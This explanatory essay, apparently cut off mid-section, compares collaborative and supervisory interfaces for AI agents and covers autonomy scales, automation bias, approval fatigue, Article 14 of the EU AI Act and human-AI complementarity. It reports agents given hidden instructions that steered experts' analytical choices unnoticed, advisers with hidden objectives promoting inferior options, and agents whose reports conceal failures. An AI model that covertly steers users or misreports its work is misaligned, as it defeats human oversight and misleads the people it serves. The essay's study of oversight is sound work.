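# Designing Interfaces for Human-AI Collaboration Rather Than Supervision

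## What separates collaboration from supervision in an interface

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result. Researchers study it mainly in human-computer interaction, the field concerned with how people use computers, and draw on human factors (the engineering of work that people do with machines), the philosophy of action and the psychology of conversation. The subject became important in practice with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no instruction between steps. An agent can finish a long piece of work before anyone looks at it. The person's remaining role then depends largely on the interface, because people can act only through the controls it gives them.

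In a supervisory interface, the system decides or acts, and the person monitors, approves, rejects or stops it. In a collaborative interface, the person and the system both shape the goal, the options and the choice before these are settled.

### One task, two screens

Suppose a grants officer at a charitable foundation has 60 applications and money to fund 10. An AI agent has read all 60, along with the applicants' accounts and the foundation's past awards.

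One version of the software, the approval screen, shows the officer a list of ten names, each with a paragraph of reasons, and two buttons below it, "approve" and "reject". The agent has already decided what makes a good application, how much to weigh a charity's finances against the need in its district, and how to resolve the close calls.

The other version, the shared screen, opens with a draft list of criteria instead of a ranking. The agent took the criteria from the foundation's call for proposals. The officer strikes one out, adds another and changes the weights. The agent then puts side by side two applications that the criteria don't separate: an established charity asking for its fourth grant, and a new group in a district where the foundation has never funded anything. The officer prefers the new group and writes down why. The shortlist shifts, and the agent notes that the same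 reason would lift the applications in 14th and 19th place. The officer knows that one of those two charities has just lost its director, which no document mentions, and types that in. After perhaps an hour, the officer and the agent have a list of ten.

The same agent could run behind a collaborative interface or a supervisory one. The central claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. The paper defines autonomy as how far developers designed the agent to run without the user's involvement, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action still has low autonomy.

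### Supervisory control and its scales

The approval screen descends from supervisory control, a way of running remote machines that engineers applied to seabed robots in the 1970s. Instead of steering each movement by hand, a person at the surface let a computer run the robot for short periods under restricted conditions, watched the displays, and occasionally reprogrammed it or took over the controls.

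Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ordered the ways to divide work between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale, which later writers usually reprint in shortened form. At level 1 the person does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers a full set of options, then a narrowed set, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterward at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it does the whole job without involving the person.

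The approval screen sits at level 5. The shared screen is harder to place. Its agent reads 60 files, scores them and recomputes a shortlist in seconds, which is a lot of automation, yet the officer has more say than at level 5 and arguably more than at level 3. The scale misses this because it records who selects an action and who carries it out, but not who decided what a good action would be. It also has only one dimension, so any increase in automation looks like a loss of human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long criticized that assumption. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026) recounts his position that future systems should keep both human control and automation high.

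The engineers of the 1970s understood more than the scale shows. They distinguished trading control, where a person and a computer hand a task back and forth, from sharing it, where both work on the same task at the same time. Their supervisor also planned the job, gave the orders and stepped in when something went wrong, most of which the officer with two buttons can't do.

Newer scales describe the person's part more fully. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and places them in the line of scales that began with the undersea scale. Each level is named after the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected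 the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

A user acting as an operator does the planning, while the agent supplies search queries, summaries and code completions. A collaborator gets a draft plan, edits it directly and divides the work with the agent. In one example, the user has the agent read reports but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Both put their findings in a shared document that the user can edit, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time. A consultant may be unable to edit the work directly or take it over. The agent asks for preferences and direction, the user comments, and the agent regenerates the plan. An approver sees the plan for information only. The agent picks the datasets, asks the user for passwords, and near the end asks the user to confirm that the report will be a casual document in bullet points. An observer has an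 activity log and an emergency off-switch.

The report's format is a minor example, but it shows where collaboration stops better than the definitions do. The agent might ask a consultant an open question about what the report should be like, but it shows an approver a format it has already chosen and offers others if the approver rejects it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will drift into "meaningless rubber stamping", a form of overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when one's own knowledge or a check would have shown it to be wrong or unsuitable. On the grants officer's approval screen, one click approves ten choices the agent has already made, along with all the criteria behind them.

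The word "collaborator" has different meanings in different schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares these user roles with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the collaborator at level 3 and the term means co-equal coordination of goals and tasks. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user is the collaborator at level 2, and the AI becomes more independent at higher levels. Researchers have also used the term loosely. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on software that advises clinicians, notes that a great deal of research on human-AI teams, including its own team's earlier studies, rests on a single situation, in which the system produces an output such as a yes-or-no diagnosis and the user accepts or rejects it. A fair part of the published evidence about "collaboration" therefore comes from studies of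 approval screens.

### Joint work

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, started from a different complaint. The computers of the day solved problems that somebody had already formulated, and the programmer had to foresee every alternative. Many problems do not arrive in that state. Licklider wanted the computer in the "formulative" part of the work, turning up flaws in the reasoning while the person was still finding out what the question was. People would set the goals, determine the criteria and judge the results. The machine would do the routine work that fills the time between decisions, and there was plenty of it. Keeping track of working hours in 1957, Licklider found that about 85 per cent of supposed "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs, putting other people's figures into comparable form. (This was a sample of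 one, as Licklider admitted.)

The essay also describes systems without such a partnership, which it calls "humanly extended machines". Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the people who remained did whatever had proved infeasible to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". An officer who clicks to authorise a machine's list has a similar role.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a type of expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, in which the machine controls which data to collect, the person collects them, the machine offers a solution, and the person accepts or overrides it. Woods wrote that designers of such systems are in effect using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. The article contrasts this with studies by Alty and Coombs of people who took computing problems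 to a human adviser. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser kept control, asked for specific facts and then gave a solution, often to a problem that was close to the visitor's but not the same. In the better meetings, the two shared control, and each went outside their own field to help work out what the problem was.

The better meetings were a joint activity, in which each party adjusts to the other as they work toward a shared goal. Grosz and Kraus (1996), writing about teams of people and computers, likewise treated collaboration as a special type of coordinated activity in which participants work jointly to satisfy a shared goal. Coordination alone isn't enough for collaboration. Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but we wouldn't say they are going for a walk together.

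"Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), by the philosopher Michael Bratman, proposes three conditions that set collaboration apart. Each party responds to the other's intentions and actions, is committed to the joint activity, and is committed to supporting the other's efforts in it. The parties must also intend to act through subplans that mesh, and this must be common knowledge between them. Suppose two people intend to paint a house together, but one means to paint it all red and the other all blue. Their subplans do not mesh, so they need to settle the color before they start.

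Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, rejected the idea that one party can intend another's actions, but kept the parts a designer can use: each party adjusts when the other changes course, takes on some actions purely to support the other's, and keeps the subplans meshing as circumstances change. Subplans can easily clash in grant-making. If the officer wants the ten awards spread across districts and the agent ranks each application on its own merits, the agent may recommend ten sound applications from only two districts. The officer may never notice the clash on the approval screen, because the applications look just as sound however many districts they come from.

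*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an account of how two parties in a conversation find out that their plans clash. The account rests on common ground, which is what the parties to a joint activity know and know that they share. They add to it in two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and then Barbara answers "no". On this account, Alan had uttered a question but had not managed to ask it until Barbara understood.

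People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, continued attention, or a reply that fits what came before, rather than assuming it when nobody objects. They stop looking when the understanding is good enough for their purpose. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener help repair it.

By this standard, a click on "approve" is weak evidence of understanding, because the officer may have understood the agent's reasons, misread them or never read them. The shared screen gives better evidence because each side's next action shows how it interpreted the other's last one. If the officer writes that small organisations should come first and the agent re-sorts the list by number of staff, the officer can see at once how the agent interpreted "small" and reply that they meant annual income,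 so the first instruction doesn't have to be perfect.

### Five tests

Together these works suggest five things an observer can check in an interface without first deciding what goes on inside the machine. The list is a synthesis and doesn't appear in this form in any of the works.

1. The person can shape the goals and the options before the system commits to a choice.
2. What the person knows and what the system holds both reach the decision.
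3. Either side can start, interrupt or redirect the work.
4. Each side can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.
5. The outcome would change if the person's view changed.

The requirement about goals is more or less Licklider's, and it still applies. In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu complain that users of current agent tools must either set a rigid workflow in advance or watch an autonomous run. They want the goals and the organisation of the work to be explicit objects that the person can inspect and edit as the work goes on.

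The requirement about knowledge comes from Woods, who argues that person and machine usually have partial and overlapping expertise. The officer knows about the departed director and the agent has read 60 sets of accounts, so each could use the other's help. Designers can map this relation step by step with interdependence analysis. Shared initiative, or "mixed initiative" in the research literature, follows from what Alty and Coombs saw in the better consultations. The system need not speak up all the time, and rules based on expected utility can help to decide when the benefit of an interruption outweighs the disruption. In an interface, Bratman's mutual responsiveness and Clark and Brennan's evidence of understanding take the form of seeing, predicting and directing.

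An approval screen gives an officer who disagrees a "reject" button, which seems enough to pass the test about outcomes but leaves the officer little control over them. Woods described this problem as the responsibility/authority double-bind. A person who answers for the result, but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's answer, may end up rejecting everything, or may stop overriding the machine altogether because the consequences of a wrong override are too serious. There are 60!/(10! × 50!), or about 75 billion, ways to choose 10 applications from 60, but two buttons let the officer choose only between the agent's list and no list. Separate buttons beside each name would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different answers, but every one would be a subset of the agent's own picks, so an officer who thinks the best application came 14th still couldn't fund it.

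Applied to both screens, the tests come out as follows.

| Test | Approval screen | Shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and options open to the person first | No: criteria and ranking exist before the officer arrives | Yes: the officer edits the criteria before there is a ranking |
| Knowledge from both sides | Only the agent's, short of rejecting the whole list | The news about the director changes the shortlist |
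| Initiative on either side | The agent starts and the officer finishes | The officer can reopen a criterion; the agent can raise a close call |
| Seeing, predicting, directing | Reasons appear afterwards, with no means of steering | Weights and their effects are visible, and the officer can change them |
| Outcome depends on the person's view | Only as between this list and none | Yes, across all 60 applications |

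The right-hand column describes what the shared screen makes possible. An officer in a hurry may still accept the draft criteria unread, approve each comparison without considering it and finish with the same list that the approval screen would have shown. The outcome test detects this, because the officer could have held quite different views without changing any award. Conversely, a plain approve button at the end is perfectly reasonable if the officer and the agent worked out the criteria and went through the hard cases together last week. The test should cover the whole course of the decision, since a single screen may not represent it well.

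No single test is enough, either. An ordinary spreadsheet lets the officer leave the goals open and change their mind at any point. But it fails on knowledge and initiative, because it can't read the applications or point out that two of them deserve another look.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe AI in the vocabulary of partnership. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) counted over 2,250 papers containing the phrase on Google Scholar by December 2022 and argued against using it. Sarkar's main objection is that calling the software a collaborator gives it credit for the work of the people who labelled the examples it learned from, many of them badly paid workers in poor countries. On this view, human-AI collaboration is collaboration between humans, with the workers distant and hidden. Sarkar cites a *Time* magazine investigation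 into the Kenyan workers who trained ChatGPT's toxicity filters for less than two dollars an hour.

Sarkar also objects that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" is inaccurate, because an AI system is a tool or an instrument, and nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". This argument seems weaker than the one about labour. A hammer does not draft a plan or notice that two applications are tied, and part of Sarkar's reply to that rests on the limits of language models trained on text alone, limits that Sarkar expected to shrink. The labour argument does not depend on how capable the models are. Sarkar also grants that the metaphor grew out of a wish to support users, in response to stories about machines replacing them.

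Evans, Robbins and Bryson reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A machine may have considerable independence in choosing its means, they argue, but at least one human always chose its ends, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. If the grants officer's agent quietly favours cheap projects, a finance director may have configured it to do so, and "my AI partner prefers these" would then be a misleading description of the director's instruction. For related reasons, Shneiderman wants designers to build powerful tools under human control rather than teammates. The debate continues, and Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, questions whether the whole framing of AI as a "copilot" or "teammate" is misguided.

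If the critics are right that the agent has no ends of its own, no commitments and no claim to credit, then Bratman's account does not apply to it, because two of the account's three conditions are commitments. The five tests can still apply, because they concern what an observer can see.

The tests about goals and outcomes still apply in full. Both concern the officer's power over the result, and the argument about ends makes them more pressing, because if somebody else chose what the agent optimises, the officer has more need to see that choice and be able to change it. Shared initiative still applies in a modest sense. An agent can flag a tie between two applications without being the officer's partner, just as a smoke alarm can interrupt people without being theirs.

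The test about knowledge needs rewording, because the system's knowledge comes from other people, namely the data workers, the applicants, and the earlier officers whose awards the agent has read. An interface can show whose judgement a score rests on, and the officer would learn much more from "similar to projects your predecessors funded" than from "87".

Only the test about seeing, predicting and directing loses real content. The officer must still be able to see, predict and direct the system. But the other half of the test, in which the system directs the officer, now describes a third person using software to direct the officer, so the test no longer applies equally to "each side". A stricter requirement replaces that half. The officer must be able to find out on whose behalf a prompt or nudge appears, and be able to decline it.

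So a designer can accept everything the critics say about the nature of the software and still have good reason to prefer the shared screen. "Collaborative" then describes how controls and information are arranged, not whether the agent is a colleague. Better controls cannot address Sarkar's complaint about labour, however, because an interface could pass all five tests while its users never learn who labelled the data or how much those workers were paid.

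## Why approving an agent's work often leaves the decision with the agent

An officer who reads all ten paragraphs on the approval screen before clicking may still decide very little. Engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed, in factories and aircraft where they had automated most of a job and kept a person on to watch it.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers had automated every task they could and left the operator the rest, mostly monitoring the process and taking over when something went wrong. People do both badly. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Taking over requires skill and a recent feel for the process, and operators develop both by running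 the process, which they no longer did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same irony to AI agents, arguing that the more a system can do, the less prepared its overseer is to step in when it matters most.

Two ideas from this research help with diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in the work they are responsible for, and people lose it when they stop taking part.

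Suppose the grants agent misreads a currency and reports that a village charity has reserves of four million pounds. An officer with automation bias notices the odd figure but assumes the agent has information they don't. An officer who has lost situation awareness hasn't looked at any accounts this year, so the figure doesn't seem odd. A warning about trusting machines too much may help the first officer, but the second needs to see the accounts to spot the error.

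People can be slow to notice that a machine has got worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians had to override it to answer correctly, and they did so only a little more than half the time. Six of the 48 volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and 18 said so when asked directly. Having the physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help.

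The task was done in a laboratory and tested a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The failure was also much more abrupt than most failures in practice, though an abrupt failure should be easier to spot than a gradual one.

Doctors don't always defer to AI, however. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI diagnosis of a urinary tract infection persuaded 372 Danish general practitioners less than an equivalent rapid test did. If the two were equally informative, the doctors gave the AI too little weight. So designers have to find out whether their users tend to defer to AI, rather than assume that they do.

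### What agents add

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the overseer's job harder than earlier software did. The officer wants a finished shortlist but is also supposed to stop the agent from doing damage, and these aims conflict every time the agent pauses to ask permission. After enough of these pauses, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

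That number is hard to interpret by itself. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93% of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how people review the requests. Fatigue is more likely if review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, if people spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

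Planting known errors gives better evidence. The foundation could include an application with an inconsistent budget among the agent's ten and see whether the officer objects. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and managers may reuse the data to rate staff. Officers can also game it. An officer who knows that reading time counts can leave the page open without reading it.

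Giving the overseer more to read may not help. An agent's record contains its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and the inputs it gave them, which accumulate faster than anyone can review them. A reviewer may be unable to find the answer to even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan halfway through. The record can also mislead, because an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always match what drove its actions, and agents sometimes produce reports that conceal a failure.

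Experienced developers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are understandable, because a full check can take more time than the agent saved. If the officer had time to read 60 applications closely as well as the agent's notes on each, the officer would have little reason to use the agent.

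People who hand over the work also lose skill, though more slowly, because they get less practice at seeking evidence and weighing alternatives. Beginners may never learn to do it. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper's strongest claim goes somewhat further than its evidence, much of which concerns AI use in general. For example, one study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from supervising an agent for a year.

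The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect a heavier load on the overseer, but it doesn't show that skills will keep declining once people have got used to the work.

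*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals with varying experience of data science used the same agent on the same hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, so judging them by completed work alone would have been misleading. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they completed less of the assessment.

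Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would improve supervision without replacing it. Developers can limit what an agent may do without permission, have it present related actions in one batch, and let software handle any check that needs no judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, occasionally have them do the task unaided, and assign approvals to people who do not gain from approving. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that hasty approvals can feed back into the training of later models.

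### A trial in which neither option was wrong

Planted errors can reveal whether an overseer catches mistakes, but many of the choices in the work have no correct answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of who makes those choices when an expert works with an agent. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

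The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention caused. Each spent roughly an hour using Claude Code to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board would keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. Each analyst had to give an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation to extend the service to all farms or end it.

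On the way they faced four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out along with the recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield for each unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
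| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every participant and every row, a coin flip that participants didn't know about decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent received a hidden instruction to argue for it. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

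On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option because their agent opposed it, the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions, and the other 28% would have been the same either way.

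Some of this influence came when analysts had not yet taken a position. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also swayed analysts who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably protect analysts from this influence.

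The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

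The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. The agent's lean raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 points. If the lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), which misses the customary 5% threshold. With roughly 25 analysts in each group, 17 points is about four people, so the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about an effect of this size.

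The agent can also influence the recommendation less directly, through the decisions that lead up to it. In an exploratory analysis, which way the agent leaned on those decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is based on only 50 recommendations, so it deserves less confidence than the 86%. Still, it makes sense that choosing the measure and the weights would strongly influence the recommendation.

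It is unclear whether this is a failure of oversight, because every option was defensible and an analyst persuaded by a good argument has done nothing wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. They object that the agent argued for one side and seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other. A reader of the report would take it for an expert's independent judgement, although a coin flip had settled most of the analysis. A reviewer looking for mistakes wouldn't find any because, as KIberblick points out, none of the decisions was wrong.

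The trial has several weaknesses. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, when registering it beforehand is meant to prevent fitting the analysis to the results. An effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on such choices about the analysis, so late registration matters more for the borderline result on recommendations.

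Ordinary agents also have preferences, though they might influence people less than an agent artificially instructed to take sides. Without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Assigning leans by coin flip at least spread the analysts across both options. If many teams used one model with its usual defaults, their reports might agree with one another and look like independent confirmation.

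Herdağdelen and colleagues want agents to show users the decision points during the work, and either give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. They also advise organisations to settle which decisions need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for it.

Asking users whether the agent helped them would be a poor substitute for such measures. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. On financial questions, these advisers shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 79% and 87% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

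### What supervision does well

Supervision saves time. An officer can read ten summaries in a few minutes, whereas working through the criteria and the close calls might take an hour. For many tasks that is a good trade-off, especially if the result is easy to check or undo. A plain approve button also makes sense just before an irreversible action, such as sending out the award letters.

The trial offers some support for letting the agent do the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flip determined only what the agent argued for, so the groups with and without the agent weren't randomized and may have differed in skill, effort or other ways. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points would be surprising if the agent made no difference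 to quality.

The agent could well have both prevented coding errors and made the judgement calls. A supervisor who checks only for errors would then see that there were fewer of them but miss that the agent had made those calls.

People may also think that they are keeping the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions (what to do), while the agent makes most of the execution decisions (how to do it). But a decision that looks like execution can also be important. Whether to weight farms equally or by production, for example, can change what the board does. Similarly, the grants officer may decide to fund small charities and leave the agent to decide what "small" means.

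### Redesigning the overseer's screen

Better controls might improve the overseer's job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a semester-long study of tutors who oversaw a chat-based AI learning assistant for students on a university statistics course. The tutors read logs of the conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should behave. The researchers observed them, held workshops to find out what they needed, and redesigned the screen using research on what makes a job good to do. The tutors used the new version in the last weeks of the semester, so the researchers could explore how the screen affected the tutors' work and their view of that work.

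One obstacle lay beyond the reach of any screen. The lecturer wanted to know how good the tutors' feedback was before letting it change the assistant, so the researchers used it to update the model only once, as part of their intervention. For most of the semester a tutor could write a careful correction and the assistant would carry on as before. A clearer form might make such feedback easier to write, but only the lecturer could decide whether it would have any effect. (There may have been good reasons for caution, since tutors can be wrong too.)

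The tutors already had most of a semester's experience when they got the new screen, so it would be hard to tell how much of any change came from the design. Still, the study suggests that designers should check what happens after an overseer objects before they redesign an approval screen. If little happens, they should fix that first.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the system's outputs, and intervene in its operation. High-risk uses include hiring and decisions about public benefits, though a private foundation's grants agent would probably fall outside the category.

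Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The consolidated text of the Act shows the current date for compliance.

The analysts in the Anthropic trial had most of what the article describes. They could question the agent, disregard its suggestions and overrule it at any time, but the coin still determined most of their decisions. The duty to stay alert to automation bias is especially hard to meet. In the heart-sound study, 30 of the 48 physicians did not say that the AI had got worse, even when the researchers asked.

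Ben Green (2022) had already made the general argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies. Green argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm because the presence of a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. The overseer takes the blame for decisions they had little power to change, much as in Woods's double-bind.

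Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but thinks the research and Article 14 both focus too much on one person and one machine. In Banks's view, the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people around the system. The tutors' case fits this view, because the lecturer controlled what happened to their feedback.

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public would review the case before adoption. The grants officer's foundation could do something similar on a small scale. Before buying the software, it could give several officers lists with planted errors and others lists drawn up under different criteria, then check whether the awards they approved differed from the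 agent's picks.

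## Deciding whether a decision should be shared

A grants officer makes dozens of decisions in a funding round, and most of them don't justify an hour at the shared screen. The foundation can have the officer supervise a decision, share it with the agent, or delegate it to the agent, in which case nobody reviews it unless something goes wrong. Sharing takes the most time, so a designer needs some reason to expect it to lead to a better decision.

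### Better than the person, or better than both

Complementary performance means that a person and a system together perform better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and distinguish it from augmentation, where the pair only has to perform better than the person alone.

Augmentation is much easier to achieve. A poor chess player who copies most moves from a chess program will play far better than they would alone, but worse than the program alone. Similarly, a vendor can truthfully report that officers make fewer mistakes with its software even if the software would make even fewer on its own.

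If the law requires a human decision, the foundation can't use the system alone, so the easier test is enough: whether the officer decides better with the system than without it. But where full automation is an option and the officer and system together can't beat the system alone, the foundation is paying for the officer's time and getting decisions that are no better and possibly worse.

### A hundred eligibility decisions

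Suppose the foundation funds only charities that spend most of their money in its region. The officer and the system separately judge the eligibility of 100 past applicants, which an auditor has since established. The officer is right on 70 and the system on 80. If their errors are independent, the system is also right on 80% of the 70 applicants the officer judged correctly, or 56. The other three combinations of right and wrong can be calculated the same way.

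| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Officer wrong** | 24 | 6 |

Now let the officer see the system's answers and decide. Assume that when the two agree, the officer keeps the answer. The 56 are then safe and the 6 are lost, so everything depends on the 38 disagreements. Let *a* be the share of the system's 24 correct corrections that the officer accepts, and *r* the share of its 14 wrong ones that the officer resists. The pair scores

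56 + 24*a* + 14*r*.

An officer who always defers has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0 and scores 80, the same as the system alone. An officer who ignores the system scores 70. An officer who always judged correctly when to defer would score 94.

For the pair to beat 80, 14*r* must be larger than 24(1 − *a*), which means the officer must override the system correctly more often than wrongly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this holds generally when the system is more accurate than the person and the pair keeps any answer both agree on.

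With *a* = 0.9, the pair wins only if *r* exceeds about 0.17, so the officer must resist roughly one in six of the system's wrong corrections. The requirement rises quickly as the officer gets more stubborn. At *a* = 0.7 the officer must resist just over half of the wrong corrections, and at *a* = 0.5 about 86% of them. When *a* is below about 0.42, the pair can't win even if the officer resists every wrong correction.

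The officer also doesn't know in which disagreements the system is right. An officer who follows the system in a random nine out of ten disagreements has *a* = 0.9 but *r* = 0.1, and scores 79. That is nine points better than an officer working alone, even though this officer knows nothing about when to trust the system, so augmentation is a poor measure of whether the person is contributing. To do better than the system, the officer has to know something about the particular case.

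Campagner and colleagues also examined seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. Their counts let us calculate *a* and *r* for real people.

| Task | More accurate alone | Correct corrections accepted (*a*) | Wrong corrections resisted (*r*) | Pair beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | AI | 16% | 91% | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | AI | 41% | 86% | No |
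| Bleeding risk, from endoscopy | AI | 37% | 85% | No |
| Small-bowel lesions | AI | 34% | 85% | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | Clinicians | 34% | 78% | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | Clinicians | 77% | 64% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | Clinicians, by one point | 81% | 90% | Yes |

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. I would expect such a trap to produce a low *r*, but *r* isn't low here.

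The clinicians in those four groups rejected about 85% or more of the wrong corrections, but they did worse than the AI alone because they also rejected most of the correct ones. In the knee study, they overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so deferring more often would have helped them.

Committing to a diagnosis beforehand may have made them reluctant to change it. The researchers also simulated the AI in all four failures, while the two groups with the highest acceptance rates used real systems. Seven data sets are too few to say which of these mattered.

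### When both make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption. Suppose instead that all 20 of the system's errors fall among the officer's 30. Then both are right on 70 applicants, only the system is right on 10, only the officer is right on none, and neither is right on 20. The pair scores 70 + 10*a*.

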